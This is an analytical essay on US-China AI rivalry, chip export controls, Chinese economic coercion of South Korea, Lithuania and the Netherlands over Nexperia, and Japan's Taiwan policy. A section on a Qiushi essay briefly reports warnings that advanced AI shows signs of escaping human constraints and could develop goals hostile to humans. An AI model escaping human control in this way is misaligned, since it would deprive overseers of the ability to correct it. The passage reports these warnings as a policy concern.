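Chinese writers disagree about who is winning. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), one of the more confident, argues in the September essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap between the best American and Chinese models keeps narrowing. The main evidence is a run of Chinese releases that summer. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their best models, which Zhou says cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones.

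Zhou also reports a widespread view in the industry that the hard limit on computing has moved from chips to electricity. If so, countries with plentiful power and quick grid connections have the advantage, and Zhou lists China's western energy regions among the places where new data centres are concentrated. Zhou contrasts these places with north-east England, where OpenAI paused a large project in April 2026 because of high power prices and waits of three to eight years for a grid connection.

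This is better evidence that China can build good models than that it can do without American chips. Many Chinese models still depend on Nvidia hardware, so a high ranking does not prove that self-reliance is working. The point about electricity also fits American companies better than Chinese ones. A company that can buy all the chips it wants will eventually run short of power, but Huawei still makes too few AI chips for most Chinese companies to have that problem.

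Other Chinese experts have been much gloomier. In January 2022, before the broad controls began, researchers at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, headed by the prominent scholar Wang Jisi, concluded that cutting technological ties would hurt both countries, and probably China more. The institute soon took the report down. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick's 2024 review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, found defence experts describing technical problems that could keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. The review shows which worries Chinese experts are willing to publish, but not how many officers share them or whether Xi has heard them.

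*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that expresses a different fear of losing ground. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies would carry on without him, and he calls the result a "cruel arms race". He particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he thinks a few companies would then keep it for a small minority. His worry resembles the one behind the window argument, that an American lead might become permanent. But he is writing about companies rather than armies, and his remedy is to give everyone cheap, open AI.

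A third reading is that America's partners will not follow it indefinitely. Zhou finds some support for this in Europe, which still gets 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia but is trying to depend less on any single American supplier, partly by using Chinese open models. The Commerce Ministry implies the same when it complains that Washington sacrifices its allies' interests. Some Western analysts agree. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that the 2022 controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest, and that both were still resisting parts of the controls in 2025.

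Resentment has not broken the coalition, however, and Pax Silica has kept growing. Zhou does not predict a breakup either. Chinese leaders who expected one would have good reason to pressure the weakest members and wait, since attacking Taiwan might bring the rest closer together.

### The *Qiushi* warning about superintelligence

Falling behind in AI would be a reason for war only if AI were about to decide the balance of power. American officials and companies often talk as if it were, but Chinese officials and companies have talked this way much less. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning its government and companies did not organise their work around human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence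 first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

The subject has become more prominent in China during 2026. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng [彭 and 曾], 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, an AI safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In a July speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (新华社, 2026), a commentary on the speech by Xinhua, the state news agency, added that a horse without reins might escape human control.

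Chinese officials were less receptive when Americans raised the same danger. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI might destroy humanity, they dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Yet Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They may have objected less to the warning than to Americans using it to argue for a slower pace while restricting China's access to chips.

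On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI shortens the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

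Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post gives two reasons for caution: some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, which would make the passage less of a statement about AI rapidly improving itself. The journal's editors evidently did not regret the passage, since its website ran it again on 27 November in a shorter article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

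Qing Yuan's essay blames certain countries for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. It argues that this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessments. The essay does not call for a slowdown. Because the opposing camps cannot reach full agreement soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan thus seems to expect the rival camps, including the American coalition, to last for some time.

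Whereas the danger in the window argument is that the United States will use superintelligence to dominate China, Qing Yuan sees the danger as AI escaping everyone's control, which gives both countries a reason to cooperate. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although jacquesthibs found little detail in the Chinese record of the meeting.

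Fear of losing control could also lead to conflict, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as one motive for sabotage. Qing Yuan does not propose sabotage. But if Chinese leaders come to believe the warning, they will have to decide what to do about American projects they cannot inspect.

jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers it a very plain idea that AI might improve itself. jacquesthibs tentatively concludes that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If the Chinese government shares that view, it probably expects AI to make countries richer and better armed without giving one of them sudden and permanent control.

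### Do Chinese texts link chips to the timing of a war?

None of the Chinese writers discussed here connects the three claims needed to support the window argument: that AI will soon decide the balance of power, that the American lead depends on Taiwan's factories, and that China should therefore act while it still can. Qing Yuan comes closest to the first claim but never mentions Taiwan. The white paper discusses both Taiwan and foreign control of technology but does not say that one should affect the timing of the other.

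The argument has mostly come from Western analysts. Triolo, for example, warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. He cites no Chinese source. He thinks officials in Beijing know that Americans believe in a decisive AI advantage but have probably not thought through the full implications. His warning is a reasonable guess about how they might think under pressure, and it could come true even if nobody in Beijing has had the idea yet. Chinese officials presumably read American strategy papers, so they could pick up the argument there.

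The absence of such a text should reassure outsiders only a little. A government that planned to attack before a deadline would not announce the deadline, because Taiwan and the United States would use the warning to prepare. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Chinese leaders link chips to the date of an invasion. If leaders who believed this would let someone publish it one time in ten, and leaders who did not believe it never would, a complete search that found nothing would lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. The change is small because both kinds of government would usually stay silent.

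The work that Chinese authors do publish is also hard to interpret because it is often meant to influence policy. Officials have reason to say that the controls are failing when they want Washington to lift them, and that foreigners control technology that China needs when they want money or effort for the chip industry. Both of the official texts that exist in Chinese and English are blunter in Chinese. The white paper's English version omits the admission of dependence, and the English account of Xi's 2023 remarks omits the sentence about containment. An analyst who read only English would miss evidence for the window argument in both cases.

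Censorship also removes some of the evidence. The Peking University report disappeared after its authors reached an unwelcome conclusion, and Liu broke off a cheerful passage about AI and communism because he worried that censors would block it. Pessimists about China's position probably publish less than they would like, so published work may overstate how confident Chinese officials and scholars are in private.

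Statements that embarrass the people making them deserve more weight. The white paper's admission of dependence is more credible than its claim that China's rise is unstoppable, especially since the government did not repeat the admission to foreigners. Beijing's actions are even better evidence, and its hesitation over the H200 fits the confident texts better than the pessimistic ones.

### What confidence in Chinese chips would mean for Taiwan

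In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* that his company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but combining many of them could make up the difference. This is more believable than a claim to have caught up, and it matches how Chinese companies have worked around the controls. Combining weaker chips uses more electricity, which China can supply more easily than advanced chips.

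If Xi agrees with Ren, he has little reason to expect the lasting decline that the window argument depends on. Taiwan's factories would also be less tempting to him, since China would not need to capture what it expected to build at home.

But if China could do without foreign chips, what is left of the silicon shield would weaken, and the sanctions that would follow a war would hurt China less. Self-reliance thus weakens deterrence but also removes one reason to attack soon. The second effect probably matters more in the next few years, because China is still far from self-sufficient.

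The confidence could also be wrong. Officials have promised decisive breakthroughs by 2030, and managers who miss their targets may be slow to tell Xi. If he learned late that domestic chips had fallen well short, just as American AI was improving quickly, he could conclude within months that China's time to act was running out. Chinese publications would give outsiders little warning, because officials would have even more reason to insist publicly that self-reliance was working.

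## Chinese retaliation against South Korea, Lithuania and the Netherlands

If Beijing thinks it has time, it can try to weaken the American coalition without a war by doing economic harm to a smaller partner that cooperates with Washington. It put this kind of pressure on South Korea in 2017 and on Lithuania from 2021. In 2025 it stopped exports from a Dutch chipmaker's Chinese factory, in a dispute that American export rules had helped to start. Each country made some concession or came to regret part of what it had done, but none left the American side.

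Punishing an exposed partner while sparing the strong one is a wedge strategy, but a less promising kind according to Timothy Crawford's *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011). Crawford argues that the wedge strategies likely to matter use "selective accommodation", meaning concessions or other rewards that persuade a potential enemy to stay out of a coalition. Germany secured Soviet neutrality this way in 1939. Britain tried the same approach with Italy, but Italy joined the war on Germany's side in 1940.

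Punishment can backfire because a frightened target has more reason to stay close to its protector. Yasuhiro Izumikawa accepts this logic but finds that too many historical cases contradict it. In Izumikawa's theory, states prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat.

### South Korea and the THAAD battery

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would station an American THAAD battery in the south of the country. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) shoots down ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and Seoul wanted it as protection against North Korea. Beijing objected mainly to the radar, which it said could reach deep into China and help the United States track Chinese missiles.

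China retaliated against South Korea without announcing sanctions. In February 2017 the Lotte group gave up a golf course as a site for the US THAAD missile-defence system. Chinese inspectors soon closed most of Lotte's roughly 110 supermarkets in China, citing fire-safety faults. Officials also told travel agencies, without publishing an order, to stop selling group tours to South Korea. Because none of this was official policy, Beijing could deny retaliating and could stop at any time.

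The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017, and Lotte eventually sold its Chinese supermarkets. The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated that the dispute could cost the country 8.5 trillion won that year, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. But Beijing had chosen targets that would hurt South Koreans without doing much damage in China. It did not restrict the memory chips that Chinese factories needed, which is largely why South Korea's total exports to China rose by about 14 percent in 2017.

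The United States did little to help South Korea. The battery belonged to the US Army and an American company had built it, yet American businesses in China did not suffer for its deployment. In April 2017 President Trump said that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the system.

That October, South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the country would not accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile defence network or enter a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. These commitments became known as the "three noes", and Beijing began to relax the pressure even though the existing battery stayed in place. China did not fully lift its limits on group tours until 2023. President Moon Jae-in, who had taken office in May, was already wary of military ties with Japan, so the three noes may have been a smaller concession than they seemed.

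They also didn't last. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, said they had never been a binding promise, and in 2023 he agreed to share missile-warning data with the United States and Japan. The retaliation may have helped him politically. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of South Koreans with a favourable view of China fell from 61 percent in 2015 to 34 percent in 2017.

### Lithuania and the "Taiwanese" office

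In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name. Most countries allow only "Taipei", and Beijing took "Taiwanese" to imply that Taiwan was a separate state. China downgraded diplomatic relations, and within weeks Lithuanian exporters found that the Chinese customs system no longer listed their country.

China bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports, so direct trade gave it little leverage. Chinese officials therefore pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Reuters reported that one of these companies was Continental, a German maker of car components with a factory in Lithuania. The pressure drew in German companies, which had far more to lose in China than Lithuania did. In January 2022 the German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned the Lithuanian government that some German investors might close their factories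 in the country unless it repaired relations with China. American export rules similarly affect companies in third countries when they restrict foreign goods that contain American technology.

The European Commission reported that Lithuanian exports to China fell by 80 percent in the first ten months of 2022. The loss was serious for some companies but small for the economy as a whole. Lithuania also got much more help than South Korea had. Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme, and its state liquor company bought 20,400 bottles of Lithuanian rum that had been bound for China. The United States offered $600 million in export credit, and the Commission approved €130 million of Lithuanian state aid for affected firms.

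In January 2022 the EU brought a World Trade Organization case against China over its treatment of Lithuania. It suspended the case two years later and let it lapse in January 2025, so no panel ruled on whether China had broken the rules. Unofficial measures are hard to prove, and companies that still hoped to sell in China had good reason not to give evidence.

Lithuania kept the office and its name, but its leaders soon disagreed about whether the name had been worth the dispute with Beijing. President Gitanas Nausėda called the name a mistake in January 2022, and the government that took office after the 2024 election wanted to restore normal relations with Beijing. No other EU government copied the name in the three years after the office opened. If Beijing mainly wanted to deter other European governments, it may have achieved more with them than with Lithuania.

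### ASML and the controls of 2023

The Netherlands was a much more important target because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping these machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it also began to require export licences for the better models of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines.

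Japan introduced similar restrictions that July. According to Sojun Park's *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), Washington had persuaded Tokyo to act after a surge in exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following the American lead would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers.

Beijing's response was mild. Three days after the Dutch government published its export rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The requirement applied to sales to every country, not just the Netherlands. ASML went on selling older machines to Chinese customers, who bought so many that China became its largest market for a time. China could not easily punish ASML because it could not get the company's machines and spare parts anywhere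 else.

Nexperia, another Dutch chip company, was far easier for China to hurt. It makes cheap, basic components such as transistors, and supplies about 40 percent of those the European car industry needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025). Most of its chips went to China for assembly, testing or packaging, and a Chinese company, Wingtech, had bought it in 2019.

### The seizure of Nexperia

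The order of events matters for deciding who drew whom into the dispute. Bruegel dates the main steps as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The United States puts Wingtech on its Entity List, a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. |
| 29 September 2025 | Washington extends the restrictions to foreign affiliates of listed companies, which catches Nexperia. |
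| 30 September | Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, uses a Cold War law to take temporary control of Nexperia. |
| 4 October | China halts exports of chips from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree on a truce at Busan, in South Korea, and Washington suspends the new rule for a year. |
| 9 November | China lifts the export ban. |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order. |

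The Affiliates Rule, the American change of 29 September, covers any company at least 50 percent owned by a listed one. The Dutch law, the Goods Availability Act, let Karremans block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued. In a separate case Nexperia officials brought, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. The court also put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

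The export ban hit carmakers within weeks. Noah Tan (2026) writes in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that Volvo and Volkswagen warned of imminent factory closures, and that European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026. Daily Sabah reported a Deutsche Bank forecast that German car production would fall by 10 percent, or 30 percent in the worst case.

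The shortage caused by the dispute between China and the Netherlands led Honda, a Japanese company, to halt or cut production at some of its overseas plants. In November 2025, Honda lowered its forecasts for the year ending in March 2026. It expected to ship 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America because of the shortage, according to WardsAuto. It estimated the cost at 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, according to The Nation's *Honda lowers full-year profit forecast* (2025).

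The Dutch government had little part in the deal that ended the shortage. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) records that China and the United States "informed" it of their agreement, under which China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume supplies. The United States helped its ally by getting that promise, but it was also settling its own trade war. Karremans then had to make a concession of his own, which Bruegel attributes to enormous Chinese pressure and which he described as a response to China's goodwill. China had first punished the Dutch and then rewarded them separately from the Americans, and the separate reward is closer to the kind of wedge Crawford recommends.

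### Did American rules draw The Hague in?

The timing suggests that the United States influenced the Dutch decision on Nexperia. Karremans acted one day after the Affiliates Rule appeared, under a law that no minister had invoked since 1952. At a meeting on 12 June 2025, American officials had warned the Dutch foreign ministry that Zhang would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia was "to qualify for the exemption from the entity list", according to minutes made public in the court's ruling and quoted by KION. *Nexperia-gate* (van Gerven, 2025) points out that the research firm Rhodium Group had already written in March that the United States wanted to push The Hague "to finish the job on the Nexperia clawback".

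Karremans told reporters that the Netherlands had "absolutely not" acted under American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). His government said it acted because of the improper transfer of Nexperia's assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company. He later told parliament that the first stages of Nexperia's chip production would soon have disappeared from Europe if he had done nothing.

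There is good evidence that the Dutch had concerns of their own. In late 2023, a year before Washington listed Wingtech, Nexperia's managers asked the ministry to help them get the firm recognised as a Dutch company. They had reason to worry about its Chinese ownership, since the British government had forced Nexperia to give up a chip factory in Wales. The managers wanted an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder, but Zhang rejected their plans. Court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) show that he dismissed several Dutch managers. He also told Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, though it needed only about a third of that. The judges thought his conduct "bordered on recklessness".

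But the American rules probably influenced Zhang as well. Bruegel argues that Nexperia's European base had been useful to Wingtech because it kept Nexperia outside the American controls. Once the controls covered Nexperia too, Zhang had less reason to keep production in Europe. When the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". According to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), the court also found that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. The conduct that alarmed the Dutch government may therefore have been partly a reaction to the American controls.

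The Netherlands would probably have clashed with Zhang anyway. Without the American rule, though, it might have relied on the courts and the slow reforms the managers had proposed, and it probably would not have needed an emergency order on 30 September. Maria Demertzis (2025) similarly argues that the American measures gave the Netherlands more reason to separate the company from its owner, since doing so would preserve the company's access to American technology.

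The Netherlands was exposed because a company on its territory needed both American technology and Chinese factories, and each government could cut off one of them. A treaty with careful conditions would not have protected the country from this. The case was entanglement only in a loose sense, because no alliance commitment required the Dutch to do anything. It was not entrapment, because the expectation of Dutch support was not what led Washington to write the rule.

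### Nexperia in late 2026

The dispute over Nexperia has continued after the truce. The court-appointed officials who oversee the company consider its Chinese subsidiaries effectively a separate business under Wingtech's control. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese side has found other wafer suppliers and restarted the plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

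In July 2026 the two governments agreed to encourage a settlement, but the companies have mostly fought in court. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. The court there has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. In November Nexperia filed a $2 billion claim against Wingtech in Amsterdam.

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Companies may be unable to obey both Dutch and Chinese courts.

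The officials may now look for new investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and a minority share of the rest, which it rejects as expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company or sell a majority stake. In comments published by Evertiq, they also said that export controls in several major countries could make it hard for Nexperia to keep operating under Wingtech, which in effect explains why they will not simply give it back.

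The American rule still affects Dutch decisions even while it is suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns while Wingtech owns at least half of Nexperia, it will apply to Nexperia again. Another stoppage might also be harder to absorb. Nexperia is "totally oversubscribed" because suppliers are moving capacity to chips for AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

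The dispute has hurt China too. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) adds that Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value so far in 2026.

### Does this kind of coercion work?

In these three cases, Chinese retaliation mostly failed to break up a coalition. South Korea kept the THAAD battery and later moved closer to Japan. Lithuania kept the Taiwanese representative office open. The Netherlands suspended its order but did not return Nexperia to Wingtech, and it kept its controls on ASML. Australia's experience was similar. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. Australia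 joined AUKUS the following year, and by the end of 2024 China had removed nearly all the restrictions without getting much in return.

This fits Crawford's argument that threats push allies together. Beijing looks more successful if its aims were narrower than dividing the allies, since it got a pause in South Korean missile cooperation and the suspension of the Dutch order. The Nexperia export ban may not have been meant to divide them, because Beijing had a Chinese investor to defend and would probably have reacted in much the same way without US involvement.

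Chinese coercion may also work best where the threat of sanctions is enough to change a government's policy. If a government quietly decides against allowing a Taiwanese office, or asks Washington for a weaker export rule, the concession doesn't appear in trade statistics. Lists of Chinese sanctions therefore omit some of China's successes, just as lists of American wars omit attacks that alliances deterred. However, these disputes did not deter Japan's prime minister from making a remark about Taiwan that brought similar measures in November 2025.

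The United States may threaten the coalition's unity more than China does. Park argues that export controls cost some allied economies more than others, and that Washington must acknowledge and offset those costs if it wants allies to keep cooperating. The controls cannot work unless they cover Japanese and Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips, but companies in those countries have deep ties to Chinese customers.

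American sales of the H200 chip to China make the problem worse by giving Beijing a chance to divide Washington from its allies. Tan points out that making the chip requires ASML's best machines, which the Netherlands has refused to sell to China at considerable cost to itself. An American company now earns money in China from chips made with equipment that a Dutch company may not sell there. Pablo Chavez of CNAS, quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington".

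### Collective economic defence

China's treatment of Lithuania helped persuade the EU to adopt its anti-coercion instrument, which came into force in December 2023. The instrument lets the EU respond with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts when a foreign country uses trade or investment to force a political decision on a member state. A weighted majority of member governments must first agree that this is happening, so no single government can veto the finding.

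The procedure is slow, however. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the governments then have about two more to decide. China's ban on Nexperia exports lasted five weeks. The instrument might discourage a long campaign like the one against Lithuania, but it would do little against a sudden supply cutoff that closes factories within a month.

Tan wants a faster response that includes the United States. If the allies had agreed on it beforehand, they would all have responded to a Chinese ban on Nexperia chips by restricting exports of goods that China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. The threat would be large because the EU and the United States each buy 15 to 16 percent of China's exports, and American allies have a combined economy of about $35 trillion, on top of the United States' $30 trillion. Tan admits that a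 promise to retaliate together deters only if every member keeps it, and that the Trump administration's suspicion of its allies makes this difficult.

The main objection is that a promise like this commits more states to each quarrel. This is the alliance security dilemma applied to trade. A firm promise would make Beijing more cautious but could make a member careless about provoking Beijing, because others would share the consequences. Lithuania might have thought even less about the name of the office. Military pacts that apply only when an outsider attacks have been safer than unconditional ones, and a trade pact could copy that condition. The condition would be hard to apply, though, because the parties rarely agree on who started a trade dispute. In the Nexperia case, Beijing could say that the Dutch seizure came first, and the Dutch could point to Zhang's conduct. Under Tan's plan,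 Japan and South Korea would have had to restrict their trade with China over a Dutch emergency order that followed an American rule, though they had no say in either.

Some of Tan's other proposals carry less of this risk. Washington could consult its allies before it changes export rules, to give them time to prepare. Allied governments could also invest together in plants outside China that assemble and test basic chips, perhaps through Pax Silica. Tan notes that the first country to move production out of China bears most of the cost while others wait, which is a reason to invest jointly. Credit for harmed companies, like the credit Taiwan and the United States offered Lithuania, also shares the cost without requiring anyone to retaliate. Such help would probably deter Beijing less than a threat of joint sanctions, but it would reduce what China can gain by singling out one country, and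 allies could still contribute if they disagreed with how the dispute began.

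## Japan after the prime minister's Taiwan remark of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister since October, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could give Japan legal grounds to use force. China punished Japan throughout the following year, partly with methods it had used against South Korea and Lithuania. The United States said little in Takaichi's support, even though her answer had been about helping American forces. Japan experienced entanglement and abandonment at the same time, although a junior ally is supposed to be able to reduce the risk of one by accepting more risk of the other.

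### When Japanese law allows force

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades governments took it to allow force only if someone attacked Japan itself. In September 2015, after street protests and more than 200 hours of debate, parliament passed security laws that allowed force in a second case. Many opponents feared that the laws would drag Japan into American wars.

*Japan's Security Policy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists three conditions that must now be met before Japan can legally use force. First, Japan must have been attacked, or an attack on a foreign country with close ties to Japan must threaten Japan's own survival and clearly endanger its people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Second, Japan must have no other appropriate way to repel the attack and survive. Third, it must use no more force than necessary.

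An attack on another country that meets the first condition creates a "survival-threatening situation". The law does not list examples, so the government must judge each case on all the information available. The cabinet then adopts a response plan and asks parliament to approve it. Parliament must in principle agree before the prime minister orders troops to fight, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Development of Legislation for Peace and Security*. In a less serious "important influence situation", Japan can support American forces without fighting.

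| Category | Trigger | What Japan may do |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack on Japan | An attack on Japanese territory, including American bases there | Use force to defend itself |
| Survival-threatening situation | An attack on a close partner that endangers Japan's own survival | Use force alongside the partner |
| Important influence situation | A conflict that could lead to an attack on Japan if nobody responds | Supply and repair American ships, rescue survivors and inspect cargoes, but not where fighting is under way |

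An attack on Taiwan alone fits the middle row badly. Japan does not recognise Taiwan as a country, so it is unclear whether Taiwan could be the "foreign country" in the law. Mirna Galic writes in War on the Rocks' *Japan's Authorities in a Taiwan Contingency* that every example the government gave when it proposed the law involved the United States. Japan depends on American forces for its own defence, so an attack that weakened them could endanger Japan in a way that an attack on Taiwan would not. Galic therefore thought that Chinese missiles fired at American ships were more likely to bring Japan in than an invasion of the island. Takaichi seems to agree. The Standard's *Japan PM says survival threat triggering joint defense unlikely beyond US* reports that she later told parliament there was only a "very limited" chance that an attack on any country but the United States would meet the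 conditions.

### How American bases could bring Japan in first

Japan could be at war before its cabinet had discussed any of this. A Chinese strike on an American base in Japan would fall under the first row of the table. RAND's *A Taiwan Contingency and Japan's Counterstrike Debate* (2021) warns that the two allies might not get to choose whether to respond, because China could draw them in from the start. Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister and Takaichi's mentor, thought China could not conquer Taiwan without entering Japanese territory, waters or airspace, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022). Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island, is about 70 miles from Taiwan.

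If China did not attack the bases, Tokyo would have to decide how the United States could use them. Washington would have to hold "prior consultation" with Tokyo before American aircraft took off from Okinawa to fight over the Taiwan Strait. *Exchanged Notes, Regarding the Implementation of Article VI* (1960), in "The World and Japan" Database, sets this requirement and also applies it to major changes in the American forces deployed to Japan and in their equipment.

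The notes do not state that Japan can refuse. But President Eisenhower assured the Japanese prime minister the same day that Washington did not intend to act "contrary to the wishes of the Japanese Government" in these matters, according to an American document published by the National Security Archive. This amounts to a political veto, though not quite a legal one. The two governments also secretly agreed to loosen the rule for an emergency in Korea.

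Tokyo has never said publicly how it would answer an American request to use bases in Japan to defend Taiwan. Agreeing would make the bases targets, while refusing would certainly make an American defence of Taiwan much harder and might end the alliance. Japan's answer would therefore probably be the decision that matters most for its entanglement. It would come before any finding that the country's survival was threatened, and would involve no Japanese weapons.

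The 2015 law matters most if China fights American forces at sea but does not attack Japan, hoping Tokyo will stay out. Takaichi's answer was about such a case.

### What Takaichi said

Katsuya Okada, a former foreign minister now in opposition, had asked Prime Minister Takaichi which circumstances would count as a survival-threatening situation. She described China trying to take Taiwan by force and blockading it with warships, the United States coming to Taiwan's aid, and fighting breaking out as a result. She said this could become a survival-threatening situation "no matter how you look at it", as translated in Adnkronos' *FOCUS* (2025).

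Prime Minister Takaichi added several qualifications that received less attention. She said that a line of civilian ships blocking the way would not be enough to count as an existence-threatening situation, that the government would have to judge the actual circumstances, and that it would not necessarily respond to the worst case with military action. A translated record of the exchange was published with Kanahara's *Reflections on Prime Minister Takaichi's Remarks on Existence-Threatening Situations* (2025), which stresses that little in the remark was new, since Japan had spent several decades building the legal means to support American forces in a regional war. RAND's *Japan Should Help Sink China's Invasion Fleet* (2026) calls for Tokyo to promise much more, but it also says that the statement "was not a war pledge".

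Earlier leaders had come close to saying the same thing. In 2021 Taro Aso, then deputy prime minister, said that a major problem in Taiwan could relate to a survival-threatening situation, and former prime minister Abe said that an emergency for Taiwan would be one for Japan. But no sitting prime minister had described a specific case before. American intelligence agencies later called the remark a "significant shift", according to *U.S. Report Calls Takaichi's Taiwan Remarks "Significant Shift"* (2026).

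The shift seems to have been improvised. The remark was not in the answers officials had written for Takaichi to use that day, according to documents released to an opposition lawmaker (*Takaichi's Taiwan Remark Not Included in Prepared Documents*). On 10 November she told parliament that she would avoid commenting on specific cases in future, but she refused to retract the remark. Her cabinet confirmed in writing on 25 November that its policy had not changed, according to TVBS News' *Tokyo says Takaichi’s Taiwan comments don’t shift policy* (2025).

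### From travel warnings to a radar incident

The first Chinese reaction came on 8 November, when Xue Jian, China's consul general in Osaka, wrote online about cutting off the "filthy neck" that had butted in. The post was gone within days. On 14 November Beijing warned its citizens against travelling to Japan. It soon again halted imports of Japanese seafood and refused to hold a three-way summit with Japan and South Korea. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent two letters of complaint to the secretary-general.

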